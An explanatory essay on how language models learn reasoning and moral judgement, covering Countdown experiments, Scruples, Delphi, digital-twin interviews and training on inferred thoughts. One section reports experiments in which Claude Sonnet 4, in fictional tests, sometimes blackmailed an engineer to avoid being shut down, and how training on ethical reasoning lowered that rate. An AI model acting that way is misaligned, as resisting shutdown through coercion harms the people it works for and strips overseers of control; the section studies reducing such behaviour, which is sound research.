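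- **Backtracking:** giving up an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- **Setting subgoals:** breaking the problem into smaller ones.
- **Working backwards:** starting from the target and looking for numbers that lead to it.

These four habits come from a 2025 paper by Kanishk Gandhi and others. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, that paper attributed the higher accuracy of models that write traces to these habits. The steered model made about six more checks per problem, a far larger increase than for the other three habits.

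The experiment is good evidence that the feature for surprise affects how well the model plays Countdown, but weaker evidence that conversational features help in general. When the researchers strengthened other features at random, conversational ones improved accuracy by only about four points more than non-conversational ones, compared with the 28-point gain from the feature for surprise. People say "Oh!" when they notice something they had missed, and a model that produces such words more often may go on to check its work more often. If so, the benefit comes from the checking that follows the word, and a model could get the same benefit without a conversation partner.

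### Dialogue and monologue before reinforcement learning

Kim and colleagues also tested whether examples of dialogue prepare a model to learn. They used Qwen2.5 3B, a small model without instruction tuning, and proceeded as follows:

1. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, wrote dialogues in which two, three or four invented characters solved Countdown problems. The researchers kept 600 that reached the right answer.
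2. The researchers also generated a monologue with a correct answer for each of the same problems.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the dialogues and another on the monologues, and left a third untreated.
4. All three then went through reinforcement learning on Countdown, with 90% of the reward for a correct answer and 10% for the right format.

After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue-trained model solved about 38% of problems and the monologue-trained model 28%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, the two models solved 11% and 5% respectively after 70 steps, and 40% and 18% after 150. Qwen models trained on Countdown dialogues also improved faster than models without that training when the task was changed to telling true political headlines from invented ones.

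But the untreated Qwen model eventually caught up. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 steps. Its reasoning also began to include self-questioning and conflicts between perspectives, although it wasn't rewarded for either. For Qwen, the dialogues saved training time but didn't add an ability that it couldn't develop from rewards alone. The lasting gap in Llama is between training on dialogues and training on monologues, so it could be partly because the monologues were poor preparation.

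All the dialogues were synthetic, and they may have differed from the monologues in more than the number of speakers. In the paper's sample dialogue, one character gets as far as 20, another points out that they need 32, and they start again. The sample monologue goes straight to the solution and then checks it. If the other examples follow this pattern, the benefit could come from the failed attempts. Adding monologues in which one person makes the same mistakes and recovers from them could test this.

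Researchers could run a similar test on human speech with the think-aloud recordings of 640 people playing the Game of 24, because that game is Countdown with a fixed target. Those players talked to themselves, so the test would show whether spoken false starts help without a second speaker, but testing real dialogue would require recordings of pairs.

### Habits that sound like thinking

If a word like "Wait" helps only when a real check follows, traces full of such words should not always be more accurate. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared the habits that are more common in reasoning models with those that accompany correct answers. The study collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on six sets of problems in text or images. GPT-4o marked which of nine habits each trace contained.

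Their main measure, called lift, is a difference between two probabilities:

Lift = P(correct answer | habit present) − P(correct answer | habit absent)

Text models answered correctly 99.6% of the time when their confidence matched the strength of their reasoning and 20.0% of the time when it did not, a lift of 79.6 points. The table compares this habit with the three that are much more common in reasoning models. The last column controls for difficulty by comparing eight attempts by one reasoning model, Qwen3 4B, at each of 250 mathematics problems.

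| Habit | Share of traces, reasoning models against others | Lift in text models | Difference on the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that fits the reasoning | About equal | +80 points | +31 points |
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55% against 3–15% | +12 | +27 |
| Testing alternatives | 22–52% against 4–18% | +1 | +5 |
| Expressing doubt | 25–85% against 4–28% | −14 | +1 |

The high figures for confidence need some caution. GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it marked the traces, so it may have been too quick to call a trace overconfident when the answer was wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that GPT-4o rarely rated the confidence of lucky guesses as well judged, even though their answers were right. But GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses, so this isn't an independent check. Seeing the answer is less of a problem when GPT-4o marks expressions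 of doubt, because it can find those in the wording.

The self-correction results also fit those of Kim and colleagues better than the overall lift suggests. A model corrects itself more when it has made mistakes, so across all questions self-correction is partly a sign that it has made errors. Among attempts at the same question, those with self-correction were much more likely to succeed. Among traces where the judge found at least one error, those with self-correction were 39 percentage points more likely to reach the right answer. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions that reward quick recognition of an argument's form, the ordinary models did slightly better than the reasoning models (58.4% against 54.1%).

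A small experiment gives some indication of cause and effect, which lift can't show. Nyandwi and colleagues gave Qwen3 4B different sets of instructions. One set told the model to match its confidence to its reasoning, work out which area of knowledge applied, and notice missing information. Another told it to express doubt at every step. On MATH500, accuracy was 84.8% without extra instructions, 90.6% with the first set and 80.2% with the second. On another set of mathematics questions, the figures were 58.4%, 62.0% and 46.3%. The differences on graduate-level science questions were too small to be reliable. The researchers call these results preliminary because each set of instructions changed several habits at once.

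Spoken transcripts contain many expressions of doubt, such as "I mean", "I don't know" and "maybe". Some lead the speaker to check something, while others are polite or keep someone else from taking a turn. A model that learned only to produce them more often would sound more thoughtful but might give worse answers. To learn when doubt is useful, it would need examples in which someone counting bags says "Hang on, is it nine?", counts them again, and changes the plan if the number is different.

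## Tests of moral judgement in models trained on people's verdicts and interviews

Recounting Joan's bags would settle how many she has, but not whether the last one should go to the man at the door or to an absent family. Moral questions like this rarely have an agreed answer to check a model against, so researchers usually compare the model's judgements with people's. A model that agrees with people may have learned any of three things.

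A model trained on people's verdicts and interviews may have learned their verdicts, such as that Joan was right to refuse, or the reasons they give, such as the shortage. It may also be sensitive to the facts that should change a verdict, so that it approves of the refusal when there are nine bags and objects when there are fourteen. Only this sensitivity is reasoning in the sense used here. A model can have the verdicts and reasons without it, and so can a person. Students in the moral dumbfounding interviews, for example, gave up their reasons but kept their verdict.

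### Verdicts from an online forum

On a section of Reddit called "Am I the Asshole?", people describe something they have done and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers reply with an abbreviation that blames the author, the other person, everyone or no one, or asks for more information. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) turned 32,766 of these typed posts into a test of moral judgement. Software collected 626,714 verdicts from the replies, with a median of eight per post. In one post, somebody had shut the door on a salesperson who hadn't yet spoken, and all seven verdicts blamed the salesperson.

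Many other posts divided readers, so Lourie and colleagues asked models to predict what share of readers would choose each verdict. A prediction of 50% is ambiguous, because the model may expect readers to split evenly, or it may expect them to agree and be unable to tell on which side. To separate the two, the researchers had the network produce a positive number α for each verdict. The predicted share for verdict j is

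α_j / Σ_k α_k

With two possible verdicts, values of 50 and 50 mean readers will split about evenly. Values of 0.1 and 0.1 also give a predicted share of 50% for each verdict, but they mean nearly all readers will probably agree, on one side or the other.

The models of 2020 did poorly on the full stories. They did much better at choosing the worse of two briefly described actions, such as putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs or telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the models had more trouble following the stories than making basic moral judgements.

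Comments on the forum often contain reasons, but the software kept only their verdicts. It also ignored replies to other comments, partly to keep the verdicts independent. A model trained on these verdicts would learn how readers voted without seeing their reasons or their arguments with each other.

### What Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgements

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a model called Delphi on a much larger collection of 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers, mostly of situations described in a phrase or a sentence. Delphi's output was "It's good" for "helping a friend" and "It's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". Delphi gave no reasons, so it could show only the first and third of the three things.

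On examples it had not seen, Delphi matched the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. The journal version, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, adds a score of 79.5% for GPT-4. But these comparisons exaggerate how much moral judgement Delphi gained from its training. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, so much of the gap came from its not having been shown what kind of answer the test required. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000. It must have learned much of what it needed before this training, or else many of the situations were easy.

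A better test of reasoning used 259 situations in which added details might change the verdict. Delphi labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Every time a detail was added, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction as people's. When the size of the change also had to match, agreement fell to 74.5%.

This is evidence of sensitivity to facts, but the researchers wrote the situations, and the added words often have moral associations of their own. A model could learn that "to save a child" usually makes an action more acceptable without weighing a child's life against a bear's.

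Changing a number gives a model less help of this kind. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports Delphi's verdicts on spending different amounts on Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi called $15 reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. The food-bank problem also depends on a number, so a model with this weakness might approve of Joan's refusal whether she had nine bags or fourteen. But critics chose such examples because they were striking, so the examples cannot show how often Delphi failed.

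The researchers found similar weaknesses in Delphi. It had trouble judging when an excuse justifies breaking the law, according to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. Being in a hurry never justifies running a red light, but people might accept an emergency as a reason. According to the journal version, Delphi also made mistakes on unusual questions that people rarely get wrong, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs".

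Jiang and colleagues also tested how wording affected Delphi's judgements. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of these, or about 105. When the statements said that people should have the right, it rejected only 0.2%, or about 16. The two wordings don't mean quite the same thing, since someone could think that poor people should have a right but are denied it. But this difference can't explain why Delphi still rejected some rights for homeless people and North Koreans in the second wording.

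To correct such mistakes, the researchers built a second system that reasons in explicit steps. It breaks a description into parts, asks Delphi about each part and about paraphrases of the whole, and adds verdicts from ten general moral rules. It then looks for the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions among these judgements. In an example about mass genocide for a greater good, Delphi's approval of the greater good conflicts with its disapproval of genocide and with a rule against killing, and the system reaches a negative verdict. These steps can make the outcome easier to inspect, but Delphi learned neither the rules nor the procedure from people's verdicts. The rules came from a philosopher's theory, and the researchers designed the procedure.

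### What averaging removes

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) object to the whole approach, arguing that people work out their ethics through debate and dissent, and that averaging opinions from one moment can't replace the process that forms and changes them. At best, they say, a model trained this way would reproduce the judgements of the people who supplied the data. For Delphi, those people were mostly white, educated Americans.

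Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is meant to describe people's judgements, not to say which are correct. They base their method on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for common patterns in many people's moral judgements. Rawls later argued that general principles should also correct those judgements, and the researchers agree that Delphi needs such corrections. But Talat and colleagues contend that giving a verdict on any situation amounts to telling people what they ought to do, whatever the system's designers intended. On that view, conflicting judgements can help describe a population, but they can't all guide the same answer.

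Predicting the whole distribution of verdicts, as Scruples does, preserves people's disagreement but not their reasons, which matter once the facts change. Suppose ten volunteers at each of two food banks are asked about Joan's refusal, and at both places six approve and four object. At the first, all six approve because there aren't enough bags. At the second, they approve because the rule is one bag per household per week. If there were fourteen bags on the shelf, only the first six would change their minds. Approval was 60% at both food banks, so a model trained on the original votes has no data to distinguish them, which the volunteers' reasons would provide.

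This is an argument for recording moral discussion instead of collecting only votes, provided that people's verdicts depend on the reasons they give. Psychologists' experiments give reason to doubt this in many cases. Tests also need to look beyond the final answer, and the full title of *MoReBench* (2025) gives its aim as evaluating moral reasoning "more than outcomes". Scoring a model's written reasons can show when it reached an acceptable verdict by a bad argument. But a model might earn credit for mentioning the shortage and still refuse the man when there are fourteen bags, so a tester would also need to change the facts and check the verdict again.

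### Training on reasons as well as behaviour

Training experiments can test whether explanations teach a model more than verdicts alone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a series of these experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that gave it a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Before the experimental training, it took the unethical option in 22% of tests.

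The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar situations, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take that option. Fine-tuning on these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%. They then added instructions to the prompt, generated new responses, and removed the instructions before training. In these responses, the model more often discussed the ethics of the situation and its own values. Fine-tuning on the best set lowered the rate to about 3%.

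They also tried a different kind of synthetic dialogue, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The model explains what the user should do but takes no action itself.

| Training text | Tokens | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Approved behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Approved behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, on a larger scale | 85 million | About 1% |
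| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | | 19% |

The contrast between 15% and 3% is the closest available comparison between training on approved behaviour and training on explained behaviour. The number of examples doesn't explain it, since the researchers got similar results after cutting every set to 8,000 transcripts. But besides changing the amount of reasoning, the extra instructions may have produced clearer refusals or a more consistent character. The researchers also didn't test equally long explanations that were irrelevant to the choice. That control would be worth running, because swapped search records helped models solve mazes.

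The last row of the table similarly doesn't show which part of the advice produced the improvement. Claude drafted each response, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's intended values and character. Without the rewriting, the training hardly helped, so advice about dilemmas is not enough to produce the improvement. But the rewriting could have changed the recommendations, the reasons for them, or both.

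Low rates in these tests do not prove that a model weighs the facts. The right choice was always to reject the unethical option, so a model that always refused would score perfectly, just as the food-bank imitator would on a test containing only shortages. The advice data is better evidence that a model learned something more general, because that model was trained on conversations about other people's decisions and tested on its own actions. It also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, where training directly on situations like those in the test helped less. All these results come from a developer's tests of its own model.

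Anthropic describes a related method, model spec midtraining, which trains a pretrained model on synthetic documents about its intended values and the reasons for them before fine-tuning it on demonstrations. The motivation is that the same demonstrations can fit several principles, as the votes at the two food banks fit two principles. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program found that this method improved adherence to the values, even in situations absent from training.

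None of this text came from recorded conversations. Claude wrote the explanations to support the behaviour Anthropic wanted. Such explanations may be enough for a developer who wants a model to behave well, but not for predicting Joan.

### Predicting people from two-hour interviews

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected spoken interviews with 1,052 Americans. An automated interviewer asked about their life stories and views on social issues, and chose follow-up questions based on their answers. The interviews lasted about two hours, and speech-recognition software produced transcripts averaging 6,491 words. The participants also completed surveys and played games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later.

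The researchers simulated each person by putting the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and telling the model to answer as that person would. They did not train the model on the transcripts, so the results show what a model can infer from a transcript in its prompt, not what it would learn from training on a collection of them.

On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and opinion, the simulations matched people's answers 68.85% of the time. People matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the result for which the paper is best known:

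68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

The simulations' 85% score is not the share of answers they got right. Much of the score comes from knowledge that the interviews didn't provide, since simulations given only a person's age, race, gender and political ideology scored 71% on the same scale.

In a revised version of the paper, Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 and left out 27 questions that were nearly the same as questions in the interview.

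| What the model received about the person | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Basic demographic details | 60.4% |
| A paragraph that the person wrote | 59.7% |
| The full interview | 69.4% |
| The interview with a random 80% removed | 67.1% |
| A bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |

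When people answered the same questions again two weeks later, their answers matched about 80% of the time. An interview cut to a fifth of its length, around 1,300 words, kept about three quarters of its advantage over demographic details. The summaries removed the speakers' wording and kept nearly all of the advantage, so the model relied mostly on what people had said and very little on how they said it. But the summaries may have kept people's reasons along with the facts about their lives, so the result cannot show that the model followed anyone's reasoning.

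In another analysis, Claude searched 200 of the transcripts for answers to each survey question, which gives a better idea of what the model used. Interviewees stated about 10% of the answers and stated or implied about 41%. For questions about social and moral attitudes, they stated only 1% and stated or implied 24%. In one case, the evidence for a person's view of the death penalty was that they were "very liberal or progressive" and cared about social justice. Inferring the view from the person's politics is sensible, but it doesn't require knowing why they support or oppose executions.

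In one additional comparison, Park and colleagues did train a model on interviews. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B to predict other participants' answers from their interviews and surveys, and it reached 75.2%, slightly above the best simulation without training. Because the model was learning to answer this particular survey, the gain doesn't show what it would have learned by predicting the words of the interviews.

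The interviews were much less useful for predicting choices in games where participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger or contribute to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview-based simulations were wrong by an average of 0.28, the same error as predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money and reputation are at stake. Joan, for example, might tell an interviewer that she puts the hungriest families first but still hand a bag to a man standing in front of her.

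### How digital twins distort people

A digital twin is a simulation of a particular person, like those Park and colleagues built. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, a 2026 paper by Peng, Brucks and others, identified five systematic distortions in such simulations. Park and colleagues reproduced several of these distortions and measured how far interviews and surveys corrected them.

Twins built from demographic details showed little individuality. Their answers matched those of a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time, and matched the person's own answers only 61% of the time. Adding the interview and survey answers changed these figures to 64% and 73%, so the twins resembled the person more than they resembled a generic respondent.

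The twins' attitudes still tracked political ideology too closely. The average correlation between the two was 0.26 among real participants, 0.57 among twins built from demographic details, and 0.38 among those with interviews and surveys. A model that relies heavily on ideology will tend to miss exceptions, such as a conservative who opposes most welfare spending but wants the man at the door to have a second bag.

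Five psychology experiments tested how the twins' responses changed with the facts. Some of these facts were morally relevant, such as whether somebody had caused harm on purpose. The usual measure of an effect is

d = (average in one condition − average in the other) / standard deviation

The typical effect was 5.2 times as large for twins built from interviews as for people, and adding survey answers only reduced this to 4.9. With a fivefold exaggeration, a changed fact that moved people's judgements by 0.2 standard deviations would move the twins' by one standard deviation. The exaggeration arises partly because the twins vary less than people do, so their effects are divided by a smaller standard deviation.

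As with Delphi, the direction of a change was easier to predict than its size. In the experiment where the changed description made no significant difference to people, it made none to the interview-based twins either, but it did affect twins with only demographic details. Five experiments are too few to support a general rule. Park and two of his colleagues founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour after designing the study and collecting its data.

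### Picking out Daniel Dennett's answers

A philosopher's books should be especially good material for learning someone's reasoning, because they spell out arguments that most people leave unstated. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), Dennett answered ten philosophical questions and the model produced four answers to each. Then 425 participants tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five.

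Guessing at random would give 20%, and people without a background in philosophy did little better. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time. If an expert recognises the real answer with probability k and otherwise guesses, then

k + (1 − k) / 5 = 0.51

which gives a k of about 0.39. On this simple model, experts recognised Dennett in about two cases out of five. They also chose his answer about four times as often as the average machine answer. The imitation was good, but experts could still tell the difference fairly often.

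Like a Turing test, the experiment measures whether people can tell two sources apart. It doesn't support the conclusion *From Text to Discovery* (2026) draws from it, that language models can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning, particularly for readers who aren't specialists. Readers who can't tell the sources apart may know too little about Dennett's arguments to notice a bad one. An expert can also be misled by an answer that uses Dennett's vocabulary and takes a position he has often defended. A model could produce that answer by recalling his conclusions, much as the food-bank imitator repeats Joan's refusals.

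Even if participants had been unable to tell the model's answers from Dennett's, this possibility would remain, because they judged only finished answers. They did not see whether the model would drop a conclusion if one of Dennett's premises turned out to be false, or keep it if a changed detail was irrelevant to his argument. A test of shared reasoning would present both kinds of change to the philosopher and the model separately, and score whether they revise the same conclusions. The result would not depend on whether experts could recognise Dennett's prose.

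## Experiments that add the unstated reasoning to the text

Dennett spells out his arguments in his books, but a transcript of Joan may contain nothing except "Not today". Several research groups have tried to fill such gaps by writing the missing steps into the training text. They assume that a text records the result of someone's thinking. A model trained on the added steps can learn them one at a time, instead of having to learn the whole jump from nine bags and eleven families to a refusal.

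A language model can guess the unstated reasoning steps, or people can write them down. Most of the training experiments add a model's guesses to web pages, many of them mathematical, rather than to conversation.

### Inferring the thoughts behind a web page

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat the thinking behind a passage as a hidden variable z, as in the formula for predicting Joan's decision. But they don't leave z hidden. They write a guess at it into the training text, as follows:

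1. A program cuts each web page into chunks of about eight sentences.
2. GPT-4o-mini reads a chunk and the three before it, then writes out the background knowledge and reasoning that the chunk leaves unstated.
3. A coin toss decides whether this thought goes before the chunk or after it. When the thought comes first, the model learns to think and then write. When the chunk comes first, the model learns to infer a thought from a text.
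4. The model trains on the result by ordinary next-token prediction, with markers that separate thoughts from the original text.

One page about a statistical method describes shifting the data to an average of zero as necessary, but doesn't explain why. GPT-4o-mini's thought adds that the method finds the direction in which the data vary most, and that without this step the results would be misleading.

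Ruan and colleagues used this method to continue pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on mathematical web pages. Each run trained on 8 billion tokens. All but one run used the same 480 million tokens of original text, repeating it or adding text that GPT-4o-mini had written from it.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of original pages, without repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
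| Pages reworded | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Pages reworded with detailed reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated chunks | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| Thoughts paired with their own chunks | 25.4% | 33.6% |

With the same amount of original text, adding thoughts raised a small model's MATH score from 5.7% to 25.4%. This was more than twice the score of the run with nearly 17 times as much original text but without added thoughts.

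However, much of the gain doesn't depend on recovering what the author was thinking. A thought mixed with unrelated chunks can't explain the text around it, but training on such mixtures still produced about 85% of the gain on MATH and half of the gain on GSM8K. The model was probably learning mathematics from GPT-4o-mini's explanations, as models may have done from MIND's synthetic dialogues. Ruan and colleagues emphasize the remaining difference and conclude that the gains come mainly from pairing each thought with its text and keeping the two separate. The GSM8K scores give some support to that conclusion, but the mixed version removed both the pairing and the separation, so the experiment can't show how much the pairing alone contributed.

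### Letting a model improve its own guesses

A model that learns from GPT-4o-mini's thoughts is limited by how good those thoughts are. Ruan and colleagues therefore tried having a model write its own. They first trained TinyLlama on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts about 240 million tokens of text. For each chunk of a larger collection, the trained model then wrote four possible thoughts and kept one at random, with chances in proportion to the weight

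w = p(z) p(x | z) / q(z | x)

Here x is the chunk and z is the thought. The term p(z) is the probability the model assigns to the thought without the chunk, p(x | z) is how well the thought predicts the chunk, and q(z | x) is the probability that the model generates the thought when given the chunk. Dividing by q stops the model from favouring a thought just because it generates that thought often.

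Suppose x is Joan's "Not today" and the model has written two thoughts. "There are fewer bags than families" has p(z) = 0.2, p(x | z) = 0.6 and q(z | x) = 0.6, which gives a weight of 0.2. For "Joan dislikes this man", the same three values are 0.02, 0.9 and 0.2, which gives a weight of 0.09. The model keeps the first thought with a probability of 0.2 / 0.29, or about 69%. These are all the model's own probabilities, so the calculation would not show it if Joan had actually refused because she disliked the man.

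The researchers trained a fresh copy of TinyLlama on the chosen thoughts, used that copy to write better ones, and repeated the process. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds, or for four when the researchers fine-tuned each model on practice problems before testing it. Choosing from eight thoughts instead of generating only one also improved the results. The models did better than others trained for the same amount on the original pages alone.

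On GSM8K, scores without fine-tuning fell from round to round, but stayed above those of models trained without thoughts. Ruan and colleagues suggest that training on so much mathematical text may have weakened the model's ability to understand ordinary language. Word problems require that ability, and following a conversation would require it even more. They did not test the method on general text.

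### Rewarding useful thoughts or simply adding them

An earlier method, *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024), had Mistral 7B write several short thoughts after every token of a web page. It rewarded thoughts that made the next few tokens of the real text more probable. Gandhi and colleagues' later experiment on dialogue used the same kind of reward. In *Quiet-STaR*, a small extra network also learned how much to rely on the prediction made after a thought, so that a useless thought did little harm.

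After training on mathematical pages, the model's score rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, without fine-tuning on either test. Training on general web text produced smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. On average, the thoughts hardly improved token prediction, and they mostly helped with difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. In a transcript, they would probably help with "Not today" more often than with "Yeah, no, I know".

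Here too, a thought could earn the reward without containing a reason. On a page about a chemical reaction, one useful thought included the fact that the reaction starts with magnesium, which helped the model predict that the first step was to heat the metal. Another contained the words "the more difficult" just before the author wrote "trickiest", so it only anticipated the wording. Zelikman and colleagues also warn that no one can know whether the thoughts accurately represent the model's processing.

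Writing a thought after every token takes a lot of computation. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) reduces this by training a model in stages until it goes back to ordinary next-token prediction without writing thoughts.

In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had an existing open model simulate an expert thinking through a document, added the result to the end of the document, and trained on both by next-token prediction, without a reward. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one with the added thoughts and one without. The model with added thoughts scored 50.1% on GSM8K, against 19.2% for the other, and 21.8% on MATH, against 9.1%. It was trained on only about a third as many documents, because the thoughts took up the rest of its training text.

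These gains are larger than those of *Quiet-STaR*, but they are even weaker evidence about unstated reasoning. The thoughts are those of an imagined reader, so they are closer to a textbook's commentary than to a record of how the author wrote the text. They also come after the document, so they can't help the model predict it. The model that wrote them had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so they may also pass on some of R1's mathematical ability. That probably doesn't explain all of the gains, because after further fine-tuning, a 7B model trained on the thoughts beat the model that wrote them on nine of ten tests, although the two had different fine-tuning data.

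Reinforcement pre-training, also from 2025, again uses rewards. The model reasons before it predicts a token, and the reward depends on the prediction. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* describes this method as similar in spirit but much more computationally intensive, since the model has to generate new reasoning throughout training and for individual tokens. Adding thoughts to whole documents before training avoids this extra computation, but then nothing checks whether a thought helps to predict the text.

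Where the thoughts go in a transcript would matter, because a comment at the end of an hour's discussion can't show what lay behind one remark in the middle. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) has a teacher model insert thoughts at suitable points inside a passage while keeping every word of the original. A developer who did this with the food-bank transcript could put a thought just before Joan's refusal and later remove it to recover exactly what she and Tariq said.

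### Asking experts for the decisions behind a reply

People can supply the missing steps too. In *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked experienced teachers to do this for mathematics tutoring. The researchers collected 700 excerpts from real online sessions in which a child in the first to fifth grade made a mistake. The tutors mostly typed, while the children either typed or recorded their voices.

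Working with four teachers, the researchers broke the response to a student's mistake into three decisions. The teacher first judges the kind of error, such as a guess, a careless slip or a misreading of the question. She then picks a strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the problem, and states its purpose, such as finding out what went wrong. Finally, she writes a reply to replace the original tutor's. The labels therefore explain what an expert would have said rather than what the original tutor was thinking.

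The researchers then had language models write replies, with or without these decisions in the prompt. Other teachers compared each reply with the original tutor's on a scale from −2 to 2, where a positive score means they preferred the model's reply. The table gives averages over four questions, including how useful and how caring the reply was.

| Decisions in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
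|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Chosen at random | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Chosen by an expert | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Chosen by the model itself | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.70 |

Experts' own replies scored 1.02. Their decisions helped GPT-4 greatly, while random decisions gave poor results, which shows that the decision has to suit the situation. But GPT-4 did just as well with its own decisions. It seems to have benefited more from choosing an error, a strategy and a purpose before replying than from anything only an expert could supply. The experts' decisions helped GPT-3.5 most, because it chose badly on its own and usually corrected the student's mistake directly.

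These are old models, and the experiment changed only their prompts. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller models, but left them out of the paper because their replies were poor. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a model would learn from training on such labels. The researchers also did not test the replies on students, who might have preferred different ones.

### Paying authors to write down their thoughts

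An earlier project, the Visible Thoughts Project, planned to train models on human thoughts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, launched it in November 2021. MIRI (2021) offered to pay for text adventures in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" continues the story, with the dungeon master's thoughts written alongside. MIRI mainly wanted to make models easier to understand, since people could read the thoughts and change them to see whether the story changed too. It also thought the written thoughts could plausibly make the stories more coherent.

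MIRI wanted the thoughts that a dungeon master uses to construct the story, not explanations added afterwards. In its sample, a student called Lior hears a shout. The dungeon master's thoughts establish that a fire mage called Morven is attacking a zombie, and that Lior recognises Morven's voice but doesn't know about the zombie. Lior therefore says he hopes Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire. He would say something different if he had seen the zombie, so the thoughts contain reasoning that the story leaves out.

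MIRI planned to collect about 100 stories of 1,000 steps each. A typical step would have 250 words of thoughts for every 50 words of story, and MIRI estimated that the whole collection would take 20 years of authors' time. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and $1 million for a further hundred. By January 2022 it had an acceptable part of one story. In March 2023 it replaced the $20,000 prizes for new stories with a rate of $10 a step.

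MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the project's closure. MIRI had hoped to build a new kind of dataset and to find someone to run the work with little supervision, but "neither hope played out". The newsletter added that a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might not be in 2024. It reports no results from training a model, so the project gives no evidence on whether training on human thoughts would have helped.

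MIRI's project gives some idea of the cost of annotating conversation. Each step has about 60 words of story and player action, so an hour of talk, at 9,000 words, equals about 150 steps. At $10 a step, annotating that hour in the same detail would cost about $1,500, and a million hours would cost about $1.5 billion. The real price might be lower, because MIRI's writers also had to invent the story. But collecting human thoughts for more than a small set of conversations would still be hard, which is one reason to want models that can infer them.

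### One tutoring exchange in three versions

An exchange from the tutoring data shows how an inferred thought can go wrong. A student asked to work out 15 − 6 typed, "it is 11?" The original tutor only called this a good effort, and GPT-4, with no decisions in its prompt, wrongly congratulated the student on getting the right answer. An expert wrote a replacement reply that had the student count down six numbers from 15. The table shortens the expert's reply, and the inferred thought and the tutor's account are invented.

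| Version | What the model would train on |
|---|---|
| Raw | The student types, "15 − 6, it is 11?" The tutor replies, "Almost! Let's count down six from 15." |
| With an inferred thought | The same two lines, with this thought before the reply: "The student took 5 from 6 and kept the ten, so the difficulty is borrowing. Counting down avoids it." |
| With the tutor's later account | The same two lines, with this account before the reply: "The question mark told me he was guessing. Counting makes him slow down." |

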